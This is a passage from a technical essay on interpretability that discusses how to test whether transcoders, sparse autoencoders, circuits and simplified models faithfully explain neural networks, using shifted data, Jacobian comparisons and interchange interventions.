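Hidden test data makes it harder to cheat on the freezing step. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition that uses such data in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. Entrants receive a mathematics problem and a language model that solves it, and must predict from the model's internals whether the model will still solve altered versions of the problem. The organizers run the entries offline on 30 unpublished problems. On a validation sample, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, they got 58% from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and 69% from one that uses signals of the model's confidence.

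### Why an ordinary held-out sample is too weak

Researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. If the same common cases make up most of both parts, a list of memorized cases does well on the test. In Olah's experiment with the absolute-value network, the repeated input would make up about 5% of a random held-out sample, and the datapoint feature would give the right answer each time it appeared.

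Suppose 200 phrases make up 95% of a dataset. A list of 200 answers then scores 95% on a random held-out sample, and an algorithm that is right 96% of the time looks hardly any better. If the researcher removes every test input that also occurs in the fitting data, the list scores close to zero and the algorithm still scores about 96%.

Removing exact duplicates may not be enough, because the remaining inputs can still be of the same type as those used to fit the explanation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produce a behaviour. They tested each circuit by switching off the rest of the network. A score of 1 meant the circuit matched the full model, and 0 meant it did no better than when it was switched off too. In one task,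 the prompt is a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about one box. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on held-out questions of that type, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

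Fitting one circuit to more varied data can make separate mechanisms look like one general mechanism. When Rai and colleagues fitted a circuit to a mix of addition problems and box questions, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit fitted to addition alone had scored −0.17 on the boxes. But nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit came from the two single-task circuits, so it was a combination of two mechanisms. A researcher who wants to test generality therefore has to hold back whole types of input, not only individual examples.

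Finding a different circuit for each type of prompt doesn't prove that the network uses different mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two groups of circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small that barely overlapped, and concluded that different sentence templates trigger different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues for a shared mechanism in a setting where only word frequency varied. In that setting, circuits found from different samples of prompts worked about equally well on each other's prompts, with transfer ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Testing a circuit on the other prompts is therefore more informative than comparing the circuits' parts.

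It helps to test each kind of change to the input separately. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested an agreement circuit on new sentence templates, on altered sentences and on 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs. The circuit generalized in most cases, but not when an adverb came just before the verb. An average over all the tests could easily have hidden that exception. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that artificial inputs and real but unfamiliar categories test different things. A feature can correctly stay off on artificial inputs and still miss much of a new category it should detect.

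### A table that matches the Boolean network on all 16 inputs

The hand-built network for $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ is small enough to show how much the choice of inputs matters. The following four-entry table is constructed for illustration and is not the one that the transcoder learned:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$
$$+\; \text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3)$$

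Each feature corresponds to one of the four inputs that make the expression true. On $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ the first feature is $4 - 3 = 1$ and the others are 0. If either XOR is false, all four features are 0. The table therefore agrees with the network on all 16 inputs made of +1 and −1.

The network and the table disagree at $(2, -1, 1, 1)$. The network's first neuron computes $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, the next three give 0, and the last layer outputs $2 - 1 = 1$. In the table, the first two features are both $3 - 3 = 0$ and the other two are also 0, so the total is 0.

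| Input | Network | Four-entry table | Boolean formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table and the network agree exactly whenever all four numbers lie between −1 and 1, so testing a million random inputs from that range would not show the difference between them. They also agree at $(2, -1, 1, -1)$, which is outside that range. The tester has to compare the two formulas and look for an input where their outputs differ.

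The last column treats any positive number as true. The plain Boolean formula also fails at $(2, -1, 1, 1)$, as well as on two inputs where the table succeeds. It fails because the network adds up the size of the difference within each pair of numbers, so one large difference can count as much as two true XORs. An explanation that includes this addition would get every row right. The failure at $(2, -1, 1, 1)$ shows that both the table and the formula misdescribe the network's steps, but it doesn't show that the table is the catalogue. To show that, we have to compare how the two grow as more XORs are added.

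### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Before interpreting a network, researchers often simplify it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications still match the network on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict the type of the next closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

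An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing internal vectors. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors on 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways. One method kept only a few main directions. The other grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. This second method is close to a catalogue because it treats every vector as one of a fixed list of cases.

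The simplified model with only four directions made nearly all the same predictions as the original model on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who relied on either simplification would have underestimated how well the original model generalizes.

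A third simplification made the opposite error, making the network look more systematic than it was. It forced the head to attend only to its top-scoring bracket, which turns the network's behaviour into a clean rule. This version matched the original on new patterns but not on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better.

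Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that complete code. The models were trained on Java, and the simplified versions matched them less well on other programming languages. The gap was larger for predictions that require exact matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a variable name, than for spaces and keywords. For repeated words, simplifying a single head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so a shift that sounds demanding may be an easy test.

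These failures can occur without memorization. A direction in which activations vary little may still be essential on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only its two main directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

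### Dictionaries on shifted data

SAEs and transcoders also depend on their training data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, first tested this in a controlled experiment. They trained a small network that takes 128 random numbers as input, and an SAE that reconstructs its 256 hidden activations. They then gradually changed how the input numbers varied together while keeping their total variance constant. The SAE's reconstruction error rose as the shift grew.

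Memorized examples can't easily explain this result, because every input was drawn at random and none recurred. The SAE's features had lined up with the directions in which the activations mostly varied during training, but on shifted inputs the activations varied in other directions.

Lim and colleagues found the same mismatch in transcoders for two language models. They compared each transcoder's 64 main output directions with those of the layer it replaces, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 11.3 (the worst possible). For GPT-2 small, the mismatch was 5.9 on the original kind of text and 6.2 on newer web pages. It rose to 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on prompts designed to provoke false statements.

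They call this mismatch the faithfulness gap, but it measures geometry and doesn't check any steps. In one experiment, they rotated the dictionary until the gap was zero. Removing the most important features should have a large effect on the model's output if the features are faithful, but the effect was smaller after the rotation, with the score falling from 0.74 to 0.44.

Their full repair works better. It leaves unchanged when each feature activates and refits only each feature's output, using about 2,000 activations from the new text. On the prompts designed to provoke false statements, replacing a GPT-2 layer with the original transcoder changed the model's prediction loss by 0.0473, compared with 0.0014 for the repaired transcoder.

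The success of this repair is indirect evidence against memorization. A datapoint feature for a training passage stays off on unrelated text, so refitting its output can't make it useful there. Since refitting removed most of the error, many features must still have been active in informative ways. Lim and colleagues didn't test for memorization, but others could use their repair to check for it. The repaired transcoder is a new explanation, though, so its accuracy on the text used for the repair doesn't count as a prediction.

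A researcher may also pick the wrong feature from a dictionary that contains the right one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for SAE features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Their performance varied widely across new datasets, and choosing features on familiar data, as is usual, could miss ones that would have generalized. The failed prediction is then evidence against the chosen explanation but not the whole dictionary.

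### Circuits on shifted images

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tried to find circuits in image classifiers that don't depend on the particular images used. For a class such as "African crocodile", they deleted each example image with 60% probability, ran an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept only the parts the method selected in more than about 95% of the runs. These settings guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the selected parts would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced one image.

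The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of image, and the researchers tested those separately. They switched off everything outside the circuit and measured how often the network still recognized the class. The table gives results for the ResNet-101 network, with circuits found on the standard ImageNet collection.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
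| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (shifted conditions) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

These results show impressive classification but a poor match to the network. On ImageNet-A, the network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuit 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. A faithful explanation would have predicted the network's mistakes. The test does show that the selected parts carry enough information to identify the class in unfamiliar photographs.

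Two features of the scoring also make the circuits look better. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. They also reported the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy on each test set, whereas a frozen explanation would have to use a size chosen in advance.

Another test comes closer to checking whether the explanation itself is stable. The researchers searched for the circuits again using the shifted images and compared them with the originals. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, although on ImageNet-O, a collection of unusual images, the overlap varied a lot between classes for both kinds. High overlap makes it less likely that a circuit reflects quirks of the ImageNet photographs, but it doesn't show what the circuit computes.

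### Whether faithfulness is more than correct prediction

After Lange and colleagues published their work on the Boolean network, a reader asked them to test the transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1, and to see whether the per-layer transcoder did better there. For this reader, unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange and colleagues liked the proposed test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their outputs would never reveal that their steps differ.

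The reader's standard is enough to reject a finite list as an explanation of multiplication, because some products will always be missing from the list. It doesn't distinguish between the two multiplication methods, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answers. However, nobody can check every input, so the main reason to trust an explanation on untested inputs is that it follows the same steps as the network.

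An explanation that gets the causes wrong can also make correct predictions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every invalid one failed both conditions. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on the string "())(", which has equal counts but is not properly nested.

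All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but they followed different rules on strings that separated the rules. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow from its attention on ordinary strings alone. If an attention head consistently distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, the model usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

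If such a head checks the nesting, forcing it to spread its attention evenly should make the model worse at applying the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues did this, models got worse for one type of head but better for the more common type. The more common heads had therefore been interfering with the rule, even though their attention pattern was a reliable sign of it across many models.

### Reasons a test can fail or be impossible

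On a small task, an explanation may be fitted to every input, leaving no new ones to test it on. The Boolean network, for example, has only 16 intended inputs. A researcher can refit the explanation on half of them and test it on the other half, but this tests the fitting method more than the original explanation. Inputs such as 2 are outside the intended task, and the network's behaviour on them may be an accident of its weights. Someone who only cares about true and false inputs can reasonably keep the Boolean formula, as long as they state that it covers only those inputs.

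The network may also switch methods on new inputs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, some one-layer models classified the separating strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. An explanation that described these models perfectly on ordinary strings would therefore have mispredicted their behavior on the separating strings.

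Larger models show a similar change with arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words and 6.8% with Italian words. They identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to sums in digits. When these units contributed little to a sum in words, the model almost always got it wrong. The model was more likely to be right when they contributed a lot, but it still often failed.

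If a model uses different units for worded sums than for digits, an explanation of how it adds digits should not lose credit for failing on worded sums. Checking which units are involved can reveal this difference, but it doesn't show what the units compute. In a detailed comparison on one model, the model's own uncertainty predicted its errors about as well as this check did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

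In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) check more directly whether an explanation still applies. They take the internal value that should represent an intermediate result in a new prompt and copy it into prompts that the model answers correctly. If the output changes as the explanation requires, they predict that the model will answer the new prompt correctly. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and a shifted version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Across five tasks, the method improved the average score for separating right answers from wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods.

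Finally, an explanation may fit new inputs poorly because of ordinary reconstruction error rather than memorization. The size of that error is an unreliable guide to how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted their combined output with a trained linear map. This reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Researchers who test on shifted data should therefore measure both the reconstruction error and the change in the model's predictions. To blame memorization, they would also need to find that the explanation does well on inputs close to the examples it was fitted to and fails on equally simple inputs further away.

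## Comparing how model and explanation respond to small input changes

Comparing derivatives can expose a wrong explanation even on inputs where the explanation and the network give the same output. The tester changes each number in the input slightly and checks whether the two outputs change in the same way. Testing only the outputs on new inputs can expose the error only if someone finds an input where they differ.

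At $x = 3$, for instance, $|x|$ and the constant 3 have the same value. Increasing $x$ to 3.1 increases $|x|$ to 3.1 but leaves the constant at 3. Their derivatives at $x = 3$ differ (1 and 0) because a derivative also depends on the function's values at nearby points.

### The same output with different derivatives

For a whole layer, we compare the model's Jacobian with the explanation's. In each, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$.

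Take the absolute-value network at the repeated input $p$, and look only at the three coordinates where $p$ is 1. (The others are 0, where the absolute value has a corner and no derivative.) Near $p$, each of the three outputs equals its own input. Compare this with a simple datapoint feature, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, that writes its activation to all three outputs. On $p$ it gives $3 - 2 = 1$, so all three outputs are correct, but a change to any one input changes all of them:

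$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Network | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.8) | (1, 1, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |

Lowering the third input by 0.2 also lowers the datapoint feature's first two outputs, although in the network those outputs don't depend on the third input.

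*Jacobian alignment* condenses the comparison into one number, the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 if the tables are the same up to a positive scale factor. Here it is $3 / (\sqrt{3} \times 3) = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

Comparing responses to small changes can still miss a difference at some inputs. At $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the four-entry table for the Boolean network has the same derivatives as the network, so the comparison can't tell them apart. At $(1, 1, 1, -1)$, both output 0, but raising the third input to 1.01 raises the network's output to 0.01 and leaves the table's at 0.

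### Training a transcoder to match derivatives

Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural way to describe what a layer does. Many different sets of weights can describe the same ReLU layer, because its output doesn't change if you reorder the neurons, or if you double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights. The Jacobian also stays the same under these changes, since it is the sum of one matrix per active neuron, the outer product of that neuron's output and input weights.

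He therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

The Jacobian penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two Jacobians. For the datapoint feature above, six entries are wrong by 1, so the penalty on $p$ is 6. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the penalty averages 0.30 per input, and the datapoint feature saves an average of 0.10 active features per input. In this simplified account, the faithful solution has the lower loss once the weight on the Jacobian penalty exceeds a third of the weight on sparsity.

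Computing the full tables would be far too expensive for a language model. Gemma 3 4B has activations of 2,560 numbers, so one layer's Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for each token. Olah avoids this by picking a random direction $v$ and comparing only how the two layers respond to a step in that direction:

$$K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert^2$$

The constant $K$ depends on how $v$ is drawn. Averaged over many random directions, the result equals the full penalty. For example, if each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 at random, $K$ is 1. When $v$ is $(1, 1, 1)$, the network's response is $(1, 1, 1)$ and the datapoint feature's is $(3, 3, 3)$, so the squared difference is 12. When $v$ is $(1, 1, -1)$, the responses are $(1, 1, -1)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$, so the squared difference is 4. Two of the eight possible directions give 12 and six give 4, so the average is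 6.

In the absolute-value experiment, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also learn to satisfy the penalty without changing its method. Olah saw it create features with large weights and very negative constants, which affected the derivatives while barely activating. For example, a transcoder could keep the datapoint feature and add three features like $\text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1.999)$, which is subtracted from the first output. Each has an activation of only 0.001 on $p$, but together they cancel every wrong entry in the Jacobian. The activations add up to 1.003, compared with 3 for the faithful solution, so a penalty on total activation favours the unfaithful solution. A penalty on the number of active features would favour the faithful one, because it has three active features instead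 of four.

Olah found that his tanh penalty helped significantly because it comes closer to counting active features, but it would stop this cheat only if it rose very steeply near zero. He also suggested penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, so that contributions that cancel each other still add to the loss. A larger step also exposes the cheat, since at $(1, 1, 0.8)$ the cheating solution outputs $(0.8, 0.8, 0.799)$, almost the same as the datapoint feature alone.

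Even a faithful transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly if the network's features are in superposition. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A perfect match would reproduce the weak directions too, although they aren't part of what the network is computing on that input. He therefore recommends matching the Jacobian more closely, but not exactly.

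Common training recipes don't include Olah's penalty. The cross-layer objective used by Draye and colleagues has terms for reconstruction, sparsity and dead features. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for an image generator on reconstruction error and sparsity alone. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* does include the Jacobian in the training loss, but to make the computation easier to read. It trains SAEs on a component's input and output so that the Jacobian connecting their features is sparse. Olah's penalty is instead meant to make a substitute computation faithful.

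### Two ways to add on a circle

Derivatives can distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer on every input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on modular addition, again with 59 as the divisor. One had ordinary attention, like the network Neel Nanda's group studied, and the other had constant attention. Both networks place each number $a$ on a circle at an angle $\theta_a$ proportional to $a$.

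The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of the two points. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the points. The line from the centre through the midpoint lies at half the summed angle, and the network can recover the sum from it using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For a possible answer $c$, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c).$$

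The extra factor in the Pizza score doesn't depend on $c$, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. But it shrinks to almost nothing when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

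The inputs are whole numbers, but the network represents each as a point that researchers can move slightly. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either one by the same small step has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. For example, if $\theta_a = 90°$, $\theta_b = 0°$ and $\theta_c = 90°$, the direction that raises the Clock score fastest is up for $a$'s point and right for $b$'s.

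Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of these two gradients on 100 random combinations of inputs and answers. It averaged 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the other. The constant-attention network therefore can't be using the Clock algorithm, even though it gives the same answers. The gradients don't prove that it uses the Pizza algorithm, since some other method could also treat the inputs symmetrically. The main evidence for the Pizza algorithm was that the output scores varied with the distance between the two numbers as the Pizza formula predicts.

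The conclusion about the ordinary-attention network is less certain. In an ideal Clock algorithm the similarity is $\cos(\theta_a - \theta_b)$, which averages zero over all pairs, so 33% fits neither algorithm exactly. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded both published networks and examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. In each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs formed the same disc in both networks, which is the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. The researchers found the same resemblance across hundreds of other networks and concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

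McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both networks follow the same general plan. In this plan, each neuron narrows the answer down to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the network finds the number where the sets overlap. They compare the Clock and Pizza circuits to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

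The two networks respond differently to small changes. Whether that makes them different algorithms depends on how much detail the description is meant to cover. The difference matters for predicting how they respond to altered embeddings, but not for determining whether they use a table of 3,481 sums.

### Features that copy single neurons

In language models, most of the agreement between a transcoder's derivatives and those of the layer it imitates comes from features that copy individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this agreement on 64 passages of web text and found an alignment score of about 0.3 for a publicly available Gemma 3 4B transcoder.

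They then separated out what they call *neuron features*, whose input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the rest of the dictionary scored about 0.05. The lower score is still above chance, since a random table of this size would typically score within 0.0004 of zero, but it means that most features contribute very little to matching the layer's response to small changes.

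Neuron features make up 8.9% of the dictionary and 63.8% of all activations two thirds of the way through the model, at a slightly looser threshold of 0.6. A typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as the neuron it copies. This fits the finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. Neuron features are also the most likely to reappear when someone retrains the transcoder.

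Other transcoder features may still reflect something in the model. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. The combination seems to reveal a meaning that no single neuron has.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined cross-layer transcoders for two small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They read this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which would fit the skipped step in the Boolean network. But a feature that correctly merges similar neurons from several layers might not closely resemble any one of them.

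### Features for pairs of words

Some of the features that don't copy neurons look like entries in a list. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases (bigrams), such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they chose the feature in the first six layers that best separated it from near misses containing only one of the words. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with the Gemma transcoder and 0.0% with the model's own neurons.

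The neurons do carry information about the phrases. In the first layer, the chosen neuron ranked a real example above a near miss 89.1% of the time on average, and a combination of eight neurons did so 99.1% of the time. So the network may represent "social security" as a pattern across several neurons, and the transcoder may have correctly identified that pattern. Or the transcoder may have built its own detector because the phrase is frequent enough to justify its own dictionary entry, as $p$ was in the absolute-value experiment.

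Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original model represents these bigrams. Their results for Qwen 3 4B give some reason for doubt. A standard transcoder had matching features for 2.6% of the phrases, and one trained to work at several dictionary sizes had them for 21.7%, although both transcoders distinguished phrases from near misses about equally well. The network was the same, so the training recipe strongly affected whether phrase features appeared. The standard recipe might have missed features that the network has. A more direct test would measure the Jacobian alignment of the bigram features themselves on the phrases that activate them.

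### Replacing features with larger parts

A transcoder's sparsity limits its alignment score. Each active feature adds a rank-one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, so with 47 active features the Jacobian has rank at most 47. The Jacobian of a layer in Gemma 3 4B can have rank 2,560. If its strength were spread evenly over all 2,560 directions, no transcoder with 47 active features could score above $\sqrt{47/2560}$, or 0.14. Real layers concentrate their strength in fewer directions, so the limit is higher. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the same number of the model's own neurons, the neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers. A score of 0.3 should therefore be compared with the highest score possible at that sparsity, not with 1.

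Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, relaxed the limit by using larger parts. In their method, developed at Anthropic, the output of a layer is approximated by

$$\sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

The factor $\phi$ switches transform $t$ on for certain inputs. The transform then multiplies the whole input by the matrix $U_t V_t$, which had a rank between 32 and 512 in the experiments. The design was meant to avoid the narrow features that transcoders had learned for arithmetic, such as one for sums like 6 + 9. A single transform could in principle handle many sums.

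The smallest of these mixtures gave a better combination of accuracy and sparsity on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On a smaller model, the mixtures also had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders at the same L0. The transcoders' alignment seemed to fall as they grew larger, while the mixtures' alignment was more stable.

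Part of this advantage is built in, because ten active transforms of rank 32 can produce a Jacobian of rank 320, while ten transcoder features can't exceed rank 10. A skip transcoder, proposed by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), gets around this limit by adding a direct linear path from input to output. That path contributes to the Jacobian on every input without adding any active features.

Larger parts are also harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell when a transform was active but had more trouble working out what it did, and they describe their results as incomplete.

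High alignment doesn't rule out a catalogue either. In the absolute-value network, one transform that copies the first three inputs to the outputs would be correct at $p$, with the right derivatives and only one active part, but it works only while all three inputs are positive. A mixture could have a separate transform for each combination of signs. That takes 8 transforms for three coordinates and 1,024 for ten, where the network needs only 20 neurons. The mixture's alignment would still be perfect, so someone would have to count the transforms to notice that it is a long list of cases.

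### Other causes of low alignment

A faithful feature can get the same score as the datapoint feature, 0.58, so that score alone doesn't show memorization. Suppose an explanation includes only $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and omits the other two coordinates. Its Jacobian at $p$ has a single 1, in the top left corner, and its alignment with the network is also $1/\sqrt{3}$, the highest score that any single feature can reach there. Comparing outputs distinguishes the two, since the incomplete explanation gives $(1, 0, 0)$ and the datapoint feature gives $(1, 1, 1)$.

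Superposition lowers the score too. If the one strong direction in Olah's example has strength 1 and the nine leftover directions have strength 0.2 each, a transcoder that captures the active feature perfectly scores 0.86. Noise in the trained weights also lowers the score by adding small entries to the Jacobian that no readable feature will reproduce.

An explanation can also be wrong without memorizing anything. If a feature computed $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2)$ for the first output, its derivatives would be $(1, -0.5)$ where the network's are $(1, 0)$, giving an alignment of 0.89 on that output. The feature would be active on a wide range of inputs and wouldn't be tied to any particular one.

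Comparing alignment across inputs is more informative than averaging it. A datapoint feature lowers alignment mainly on the input it has memorized, while noise and superposition should lower it about as much on other inputs of the same kind. If alignment is clearly worse on passages that recur in the transcoder's training data than on similar passages that occur once, memorization becomes the more likely cause. Shabalin and Piotrowski's average of 0.3 can't show this difference. They also note that they tested only derivatives, not the effects of larger interventions.

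The comparison works only if the network itself hasn't memorized the passage. If it has, its own derivatives may be unusual. *JaRS* (2026) reports such a case in an image generator that works by removing noise. For each output pixel, the researchers added up the derivatives with respect to all the input pixels, which gives the effect of raising every input pixel by the same small amount. The median sum was 0.97 on images that the generator hadn't memorized and 0.48 inside memorized watermarks. The sums separated watermark pixels from pixels in ordinary images almost perfectly. A transcoder that responded normally inside such a watermark would be unfaithful to the generator.

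## Testing whether interventions carry over to new inputs

Derivatives show how an explanation responds to small changes in a layer's input. To test one step, researchers make a larger change by overwriting an intermediate value with the value it takes on another input. They then check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A reusable step should work on a value from any input, just as Evans's first speaker uses a single state for "John" in ten different sentences.

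### Swapping a XOR b between two inputs

Such a swap is an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. For the hand-built network that computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$, it works like this:

1. Name an intermediate variable in the explanation, here "a XOR b".
2. Find where the network holds it. The neurons $e$ and $f$ hold it together, since $e + f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they are equal.
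3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record $e$ and $f$. Then run it on another input, the base, but overwrite $e$ and $f$ with the recorded values before the second layer reads them.
4. Compare the output with the explanation's prediction, which takes "a XOR b" from the source and "c XOR d" from the base.

| Run | e | f | g | h | Output i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
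| Source (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with the source's e and f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each input has only one true XOR, so the network outputs 0 on both. After the swap, both XORs are true and the output is 1, as predicted.

The 16 inputs give 256 pairs of source and base, and the two-step account predicts the result for every pair. The swap should change the output in only 64 of them, so a swap that did nothing would match the prediction 75% of the time. Copying only $e$, which is half of the right location, would match it 81% of the time. The 64 pairs where the output should change are a better test, because copying only $e$ matches the prediction on just half of them.

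A table has no such variable to swap. The four-entry table matches the network on all 16 inputs, but both inputs in the example leave all four of its features at 0, so copying features from one run to the other changes nothing. The table's output stays at 0, while the network's changes to 1. The cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained has a similar problem, because it writes the final answer directly from the inputs, before a swap of $e$ and $f$ could affect it.

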